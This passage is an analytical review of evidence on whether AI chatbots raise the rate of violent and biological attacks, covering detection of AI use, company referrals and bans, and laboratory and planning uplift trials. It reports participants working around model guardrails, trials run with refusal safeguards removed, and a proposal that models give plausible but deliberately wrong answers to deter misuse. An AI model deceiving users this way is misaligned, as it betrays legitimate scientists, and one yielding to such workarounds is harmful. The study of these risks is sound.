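chance of no publicly known attack due to AI = exp(−d(u − 1)λT)

For mass-casualty attacks, the chance that AI's role becomes known (d) makes little difference at present, because without an attack there is no hidden AI use to find. It matters a great deal for small biological attacks, which are frequent enough, at 0.66 a year, to be informative within two years. If AI tripled their rate and its role always became known, the chance of hearing of no AI-assisted case in that time would be only 7 percent. The chance would be 45 percent if AI's role became known in three cases out of ten, and 77 percent if it became known in one out of ten. Small attacks could therefore show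 whether AI is raising the rate of attacks much sooner than large ones could, provided that somebody checks each attacker's devices and accounts.

Nobody has measured d. Varga found that AI involvement went unnoticed in nearly every incident she examined, which suggests that d was low until recently. It is probably rising, because police ask for chat records more often. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 224 for other account data. In the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, it received 146 requests for content and 620 for other data. These requests cover crimes of every kind. Even 146 content requests in six months is less than one a day for a service that hundreds of millions of people use, although police can also read conversations on a phone they have seized.

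### What keeps cases out of sight

Some chats leave no record for investigators to find. A user can delete a conversation, and the provider may keep its copy for only a limited time. With an open-weight model, the only copy may be on a machine that the user can wipe. If the most careful plotters choose open-weight models, the known cases will mostly involve careless plotters.

Other records exist, but the company or the police keep them private. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user months before*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to tell the police. As far as the company's employees know, he has not hurt anyone, and the public learned of him only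 through a leak to the press.

Prosecutors and companies also disclose cases late. India's investigators published their allegation about ChatGPT six months after the Red Fort bombing, and the public learned of OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker about eight months after the company imposed it. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, criticized the company for then issuing a long statement on violence in April that did not mention the attacker. With delays of six months or more, the record of the most recent months is incomplete, and those are the months when the strongest models were available.

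Disclosure can be incomplete even when a case reaches a court. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, and police arrested him on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. His lawyer, who denies his client's guilt, complains that investigators received only the farmer's prompts and not ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. If that is true, the investigators can show that he used the model but not whether it helped him.

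In 2018 German police stopped an Islamic State sympathizer in Cologne who had already made ricin, after the CIA noticed his online purchases. A plotter who runs an open-weight model privately still has to buy materials, and sellers, neighbours and informants can report him.

### What stops plots before they become attacks

Years without an attack may also mean that AI helps attackers but safeguards and police stop them. If λ is the rate of successful attacks without AI, u is the factor by which AI multiplies it, and s is the share of otherwise successful plots that are stopped, the rate of completed attacks is u(1 − s)λ. Suppose that AI triples the number of capable plotters and new safeguards stop two-thirds of them. Attacks then happen as often as before, and counting them cannot distinguish this case from one in which AI made no difference. A sceptic could conclude that the safeguards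 are unnecessary, but removing them would triple the rate of attacks.

Refusals and bans are the most common of these safeguards. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag worrying conversations, which trained reviewers then read alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which may lead to a referral to the police.

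A ban removes one account, but the person can return, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the operator behind the chikungunya work both did. Bans probably deter less committed users and only delay determined ones. If a company bans a user without telling anyone, it also can't see what that user does after moving to a competitor.

Referrals to police can do more, because officers can visit a home or seize a weapon. OpenAI disclosed on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Its statement, as Rijo quotes it, is less specific than the HeadTopics report, which described all of them as concerning credible and imminent attack planning. One of the two example cases OpenAI linked to was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The company did not publish how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how many concerned threats to a single person.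 Nothing published suggests that any of the referrals involved a chemical or biological weapon.

The 2025 date given for the 200 referrals is doubtful. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) places them in the quarter before the October 2026 announcement. According to Mint, the company was typically referring only about 15 to 30 cases a year when its staff debated the matter in summer 2025.

If both figures are right, OpenAI's referrals have risen from at most 30 a year to a pace of at least 800 a year. Plots may not have increased by as much, because OpenAI loosened its criteria for referral after Tumbler Ridge and now reports conversations that it would not have reported before. It may also have more users and better detection. Outsiders cannot separate these causes from a real increase in plots without knowing how many conversations OpenAI flagged in each period.

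OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on the second half of 2026. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing bans, error rates or referrals by country. The number of referrals that led police to a weapon or a detailed plan would be especially useful, because it would give a first rough estimate of s.

OpenAI announced new limits in the same post. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end chats in which somebody seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may also pause an account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. These measures may prevent some attacks, but they could also make detection less likely if people switch to a model that nobody monitors when they notice ChatGPT cutting them off.

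### The arrest in Győr

A tip from an AI company can lead to police action in another country. In September 2026 an American company told the FBI about a user who had threatened violence in conversations with its chatbot. The FBI passed the tip to Hungary's National Bureau of Investigation, which traced the user from electronic records. Officers arrested a 16-year-old boy at his home in Győr on September 15 and seized his phone and computer, according to Világgazdaság's *Lekapcsoltak az FBI jelzése után egy 16 éves magyar fiút* (2026).

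Hungarian police say he used the chatbot to discuss attacks on groups and individuals, preparations, and suitable weapons. They released two quotations from the conversations, in which he wrote that there could be no mercy and that this would soon be a "mass atrocity". Képernyőidő's *Egy 16 éves magyar fiú MI-vel készült fegyveres mészárlásra, de hogyan tudott* (2026) notes that the police have not named the company and that nobody has explained how it detected the conversation.

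That article's headline describes the boy as preparing an armed massacre, which goes further than the police do. They questioned him on suspicion of threatening to commit a terrorist act, an offence he could commit without being able to carry out the act. According to 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026), citing the news site Telex, he is free while the case continues.

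Establishing whether the tip prevented an attack is as hard as establishing whether a chatbot caused one. The boy may have been weeks away from hurting people, or he may have had no plan to act on what he told the chatbot. Police had begun examining the devices by mid-September, and any purchases, maps or messages to other people found on them could help show which is true. The published accounts do not say which weapons he discussed, so the case is not evidence of a chemical or biological plot. The tip was also possible only because he used a service whose operator could detect his threats.

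## Uplift studies of planning and computer-based tasks

Since 2023 several groups have measured uplift by having volunteers plan biological attacks on paper or solve biological problems on a computer, some with a model and some without. The two best-known early trials found differences that the researchers did not consider statistically significant. Later trials, with stronger models, found large gains.

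### How an uplift study works

The researchers randomly assign each volunteer to work with the internet alone or with the internet and a model. If volunteers chose for themselves, the most skilled might all pick the model, which would make it look more useful than it is. Random assignment tends to even out such differences if the groups are large enough.

All the volunteers then do the same proxy task, such as writing a plan that nobody will carry out. Experts score the results without knowing who had the model, because a grader who expects it to help may mark its users more generously. Researchers can't hide the assignment from the volunteers, who can tell whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may try less hard.

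The result is an effect size, usually a difference or ratio between the groups, with a 95 percent interval that shows which true effects would fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it. For success rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups of n people each, the interval is roughly

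(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Suppose a model doubles the share of novices who can do a task, from 20 to 40 percent. If a trial with 25 people in each group observes exactly these rates (5 successes against 10), the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to +45 percentage points. That interval includes zero, so the researchers have to report no significant effect. A trial of this size would detect the doubling only about one time in three. With 100 people in each group, the same rates give an interval from 8 to 32 points, which excludes zero.

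### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organization. Teams of three played attackers such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. They had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. Eight experts in biology or security scored the 12 plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

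The plans scored an average of 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 64 percent of the time if the models made no difference. The experts rated no plan satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

Twelve teams is a very small sample, but the published scores still make a large benefit from these models unlikely under these conditions. The scores imply a 95 percent interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Even a true gain of 0.8 points would have left the average plan at about 4.3, in the range labelled "problematic" on the scale.

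Safeguards hindered the people using the models. One model refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. The other refused less often, but its users spent time getting around its guardrails and checking its answers. The exercise therefore measured the models with their safeguards in place, and an attacker with an unrestricted model might have done better.

RAND also gave models to three teams that lacked biologists. Two of them, with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, scored 1.25 and 2.12, among the lowest scores. The third was skilled at getting models to answer and scored 5.24, the highest. The researchers attributed this to the team's careful reading of published research and found that it had relied little on the model. Its score may be inflated, because only four experts scored its plan and they did so without the group discussion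 that lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Still, the makeup of a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model.

Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to RAND's broader statement that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. The teams in RAND's study only wrote plans. Mouton and colleagues noted that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, so the study could not show how soon a better model might produce a different result.

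### OpenAI's trial and the dispute over its statistics

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant worked alone, for about three hours on average, on five written tasks covering the stages from choosing a biological threat to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon from start to finish.

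Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Answers were also more complete, though this may be partly because chatbots write long answers. Neither group finished faster with GPT-4.

OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant. It had applied a Bonferroni correction, which guards against false positives when researchers run many tests. If a model gives no help, 20 tests at the 5 percent level should still produce about one positive result. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests the threshold for each would be 0.5 percent. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had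 tested only that.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected its results for multiple comparisons. That correction suits a researcher searching many measurements for anything interesting, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He also pointed out that 25 people per group are too few to rule out an effect.

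He is right on both points, but some of his further evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, which he compared to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able biologists in the GPT-4 group could have produced the pattern. He also noted that on one task, four experts with GPT-4 reached the high score and only one without it did. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of those five high scorers would still be in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

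GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little. No significance test can show whether that help was dangerous, and OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be worrying. It also recognized that the usual statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, while in a test for catastrophic risk, missing a real danger may be far worse.

The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time working around its safeguards. The effects of skill and model cannot be separated, so the experts' larger gain does not show that experts benefit more from models in general.

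The participants also found more dangerous material on the open internet than OpenAI had expected. Since biological attacks are rare, the company inferred that the main obstacles are probably other factors, such as access to a laboratory or expertise. This supports the sceptics' emphasis on practical skill, though attacks would also be rare if few people wanted to carry them out.

### Anthropic's trials and the decision to add safeguards

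Anthropic ran planning trials with novices in 2025, before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In March 2025, the company had written that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

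Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for using as few as eight to ten participants. Samples that small are a poor basis for estimating the size of an effect, but a company deciding on a safeguard may not need a precise estimate.

Anthropic has since tested trained biologists, and it is more concerned now than it was in 2025 about how much AI models could help them. In one trial, people with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on a written virology task as those who had only the internet. In a 2026 trial, published with Claude Mythos Preview, participants' average scores on a catastrophic scenario were 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without one, a statistically significant difference. The assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. These results suggest that a hard enough task can leave experts plenty of room to improve.

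### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The tasks came from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. Some were questions about laboratory problems, and others required programming or a long series of design steps. Participants had up to 90 minutes for many of the questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. The model group could consult several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

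The researchers used random assignment only for the programming and design tasks, which involved 47 people with technical backgrounds. Ten others, most of them graduates in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered the questions in the other six benchmarks, alternating between working with and without models. Alternation allows each person's results with a model to be compared with their own results without one. But the results for most of the benchmarks come from just these ten people, who may not resemble novices in general. They could also have used what they learned from a model on the next task without one.

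Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, an increase of about 12 percentage points, or about 3.5 times. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so 5 percent accuracy means one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, and 17 percent means one for about every five. The effect is large by either measure, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the value for no effect.

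Even with a model, participants got more than four in five answers wrong. Many questions required them to pick out every true statement in a list, with no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers measured how close these answers were to correct, the model group still did better.

The gains varied by task:

| Task set | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models |
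|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular biology techniques | Lower than with models | 25% | 33% |
| Long virology design task | 58% | 53% | Not tested |

Models helped on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the long virology task, the difference was too small to be significant. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. This fits the idea that models help most when a person does not know where to look, although the researchers had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

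Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, but they worked under different conditions. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology and pathogen questions in the table. Novices who had the same 90 minutes but no model did far worse. Still, outscoring a virologist on written questions under these conditions does not show that a novice has a virologist's expertise.

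The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, the best model got 49 percent, about twice the score of novices with models. Participants must therefore have rejected some correct answers or failed to ask for them. The main exception was a set of very difficult general questions, where novices with models got 28 percent and the best model got 21 percent. If people learn to use models better, or if models need less guidance, uplift on written tasks could grow even if the models gain no new scientific ability.

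On most of the benchmarks, the model group's scores also improved over time, while scores in the group without models hardly changed. Extra time therefore seems more useful to someone who has a model, which matters if an attacker is patient. In their notes, participants mentioned corrections of major errors more often when they had models, which gives some support to Hadley's view that chatbots help by correcting mistakes. However, software classified the notes, and the estimated size of this effect was very uncertain.

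Participants in both groups were overconfident. When those with a model said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those without one. Someone planning a real attack would have no answer key, and might discover a mistake they had been sure about only when the work failed.

Safeguards seem to have hindered few participants. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of those with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards, though some of them may have met refusals without writing about them. The classification may also be unreliable, because the software recorded model refusals for 22 percent of the people working without models.

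Current safeguards may be stronger than those most participants encountered. Only 11 percent used Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter protections. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested models without human participants and found that the leading closed models, which users cannot download, frequently refused potentially risky biological requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But legitimate scientists could waste months on a deliberately misleading answer.

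### From a written answer to a weapon

All these studies score what people write or program, and a good score does not show that someone could make a weapon. Zhang and colleagues argue that models may be lowering the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work. Their study cannot establish this because no participant handled physical materials, and they call the effect in the laboratory an open question.

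These experiments also all concern biology, so they don't estimate uplift for explosives, chemical weapons, or the shootings and stabbings that make up much of the record of attacks by people who used chatbots.

Even for biological weapons, a model that improves planning may not increase successful attacks in the same proportion. Suppose 5 out of 100 novices can write a sound plan alone and 17 can with a model. If everyone with a sound plan has the same small chance of carrying it out, the expected number of successes is 3.4 times as high with the model. But the five who needed no help are probably better prepared for the practical work too. If each of them has a 10 percent chance of carrying out the plan and each of the other 12 has only a 1 percent chance, the expected number of successes rises from 0.5 to 0.62, an increase of about a quarter. A model that also guided the 12 through the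 practical work could raise the expected number much further.

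## Uplift studies in the laboratory

Someone with a sound written plan for a biological experiment still has to carry it out by hand. Two trials published since December 2025 put novices in a real laboratory and compared those who could use an AI model with those who had only the internet. The larger trial found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. People still disagree about whether the novices' inexperience or the models' mistakes explain this result, and the answer affects what to expect from newer models.

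### Why instructions may not be enough

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words. A baker, for example, can feel when dough is ready but be unable to describe the feeling. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory biology depends on this kind of knowledge, even for pipetting, which means moving small amounts of liquid with a tool like a very precise eye dropper. The result depends on the position of the tip, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the user's hand, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Biologists learn like apprentices, by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision.

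Written protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so if finding them were the main obstacle, search engines should already have removed much of it. The main obstacle may instead be hands-on skill, which a novice doesn't gain from a chatbot that finds the same protocols faster.

Inexperience also makes it hard to learn from failure. Contamination, dead cells, a wrong temperature and a mislabelled tube can all result in the same empty dish. An experienced biologist may recognise the cause immediately, but a novice may not know which details to report to an AI model, so even a model that can list every possible cause may pick the wrong one.

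A model may be able to put some tacit knowledge into words, for example by describing what healthy cells look like or examining a photograph of sick ones. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed. Written tests cannot settle how much of the skill a model can replace. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models could outscore virologists on written questions, but the novices did not have to do any laboratory work.

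### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory in New Mexico. None had worked in a wet lab. Over about three days, they had to insert a ring of DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria would make a precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1.

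Three of the five people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five model users had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three of five for the group without the model, but describes only two successes, one on each attempt. Staff offered help to anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what participants could have done alone.

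In an early version of the study, the researchers watched volunteers use a ChatGPT model that could talk and process video. It often told them to press a red button on machines that had no such button. The o1 model seemed not to make this mistake, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future studies should concentrate on how models help and stop seeking statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but a government deciding how strictly to regulate a model also needs to know roughly how much the model helps, and measuring that requires a larger trial.

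### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most of the researchers worked for Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers.

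About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. They were therefore novices in the laboratory, but many knew some biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, 156 hours in total.

The tasks imitated parts of reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into two rings called plasmids, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants also did a warm-up task in measuring liquids and a final task in measuring RNA. The researchers kept the tasks separate so that the participants' combined work could not produce anything dangerous.

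Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The researchers had the safety filters turned off, so refusals are less likely to explain the result than they were in RAND's planning exercise. All participants had four hours of training in using models before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines, and blocked email and messaging for both groups so that nobody could ask a friend.

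Only four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. A summary from Active Site gives the rates for the individual tasks:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
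| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The best evidence that the models helped comes from the cell task. If they made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The group using the models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80 percent against 63 percent, and passed the threshold. But leaving out dropouts weakens the protection of random assignment, because the people who stayed may differ between the two groups. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, so one result near the threshold is not very surprising.

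The results of the cell task fit poorly with the view that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge. The task requires avoiding contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that biologists usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the participants completed it with only the internet. Far fewer assembled the DNA, although much of the difficulty in that task lies in choices that a person can make at a desk.

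Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of 22 of them, or 16 of 17 in Active Site's summary. These steps are not independent evidence, because the same people did all of them and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. A better analysis used the furthest step each person reached in each task, and for the four main tasks it gave probabilities between 81 and 96 percent that the models had helped people get further. The models probably helped novices get started, even though no more people finished the whole sequence in the model group than in the other group.

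### What so few completions can exclude

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The 95 percent interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The researchers had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would finish, and chose a sample that would almost certainly detect such a difference. Far fewer people finished, which made the trial much less sensitive. The researchers estimated that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at the observed base rate means an increase from 6.6 to about 12 percent. The trial would probably have missed an increase of that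 size, even though a country in which 12 percent of determined novices could do this work would be noticeably more dangerous than one in which 6.6 percent could.

The trial is good evidence that models did not enable a large share of these novices to finish the work, but poor evidence about whether models doubled a small share who could. The formula from the planning studies gives an interval for the difference of about −9 to +6 percentage points, though this is only approximate because there were nine successes in total. The researchers had assumed a gain of about 22 points, which is far outside that interval. The ratio they had assumed, a little over 2, is inside the interval for the ratio.

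To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses what happened in one task to inform the estimate for the others and allows for differences in participants' ability. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they had seen how few people finished. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that models make success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5 percent chance that the true effect is positive. (The upper end matches that of the ratio for the core sequence, but the two intervals come from different calculations.)

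This estimate uses more data than the nine completions, so it is probably the trial's best single figure for the average novice. But it applies to one task at a time. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gives 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Both estimates are for people with 156 hours, a complete laboratory and no need for secrecy. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading AI model could do.

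### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group to finish.

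The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, while the superforecasters' were closest, with 8 and 16 percent. After years at the bench, the virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though a group of 17 is too small to support this explanation strongly.

The forecasters predicted that models would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which the trial makes very unlikely for these models and novices. They also predicted that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which the trial does not rule out. They overestimated the novices as well as the models, and the result was surprising partly because so few people in either group could do the work.

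The result changed the forecasters' estimates of danger only a little. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A small change is reasonable because the question also covered laboratory accidents, which AI help for novices would hardly affect.

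The same forecasters expected about 7 percent of the model group to finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030, a very slow rise from 5.2 percent in 2025. Those forecasts would look much too low if the novices in 2025 were held back by mistakes that newer models no longer make.

### What the transcripts show

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the records of the DNA task. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a numbered collection and pick a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a model should have been especially useful.

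Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 people in the model group requested materials and that 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 made both plasmids correctly. A lack of laboratory skill appeared to have stopped the other 44.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that this was misleading. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and according to their notebooks they then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not work, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the 29 people left with a workable approach, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41 percent, about twice what the original record had implied.

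In the conversations, models often gave wrong advice, as Hong and colleagues had also noticed. Models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but got the materials right at about the same rate. The advice seems to have saved time without improving their choices, although this comparison relies on the same kind of record that Rodriguez and colleagues found misleading.

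If a better model had given all 60 people a workable approach and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group, or 32 percent, would have completed the DNA task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

Even then, far fewer than 32 percent would have completed the core sequence. Only 18 percent of the model group produced the virus, using plasmids that the researchers supplied, so perfect advice on assembling DNA could not by itself have raised the completion rate above 18 percent. The rate could have gone higher only if the time saved on assembly, or better advice on the virus task, had helped more people produce the virus.

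Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed because of clumsiness, bad luck or lack of time. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and named it their most helpful resource overall, probably because videos can show how to do the work by hand. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

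The participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded a picture, the obvious way to ask why a dish of cells looks strange. Heavier users did no better at the cell task, though this is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Novices also have trouble recognising wrong answers. They found out that a recommended piece of DNA didn't fit only by failing, when a trained biologist might have noticed beforehand.

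The transcripts therefore weaken the claim that tacit knowledge alone explains the disappointing result. Some of the barrier was information, which the 2025 models got wrong. Better models could help more, but the transcripts don't show how much a novice would benefit from them.

### What developers report about newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They also found that the mid-2025 models did much worse with badly written prompts, which novices often write. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but it does not measure what novices would do with it. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described larger uplift as something that future trials with stronger models might find.

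OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Participants in the Active Site trial had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. A more efficient procedure might still work despite a beginner's mistakes, but a model's success in improving a method does not show that a novice could follow it.

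The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in late 2025 that models with tools such as web search were increasingly able to produce workable designs for plasmids. The Active Site participants had received a lot of bad advice on a similar task. Results on written laboratory questions are less uniform. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialties, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 43.8 percent on a different test of laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54 percent. The novices in Cambridge had access to o3, among other models, so a high score on such a test doesn't guarantee that a model will be a useful assistant.

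Anthropic has made the strongest statement about uplift from a 2026 model. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' tests and risks, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements can be right if the model mostly helps with known weapons, or if its help is significant but falls short of the threshold.

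That statement concerns groups with money and probably trained people, so it neither contradicts nor updates the Active Site result. A weapons programme already has staff who can keep cells alive, so a model that plans experiments well could be valuable to it even if the model is useless at teaching beginners. The scientists in the five misuse cases that Anthropic published resemble such staff much more than the undergraduates in Cambridge do.

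### The trials that would settle it

The most useful experiment on novices would repeat the Active Site trial with current models and add a third group using the models of mid-2025. If only the group with current models did better than the internet group, the reason would be that the models had improved. If both model groups did better, the reason would probably be that people had learned to use chatbots more skilfully since 2025.

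The number of participants a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect they expected. By that standard, a trial would need about 50 people per group if models raised the completion rate from 5 to 25 percent, and about 350 per group to detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. A trial of the original size could therefore detect a large change but would probably miss a moderate one. Giving participants more than eight weeks might help more than recruiting hundreds more people, because more of them would finish and the groups would be easier to compare.

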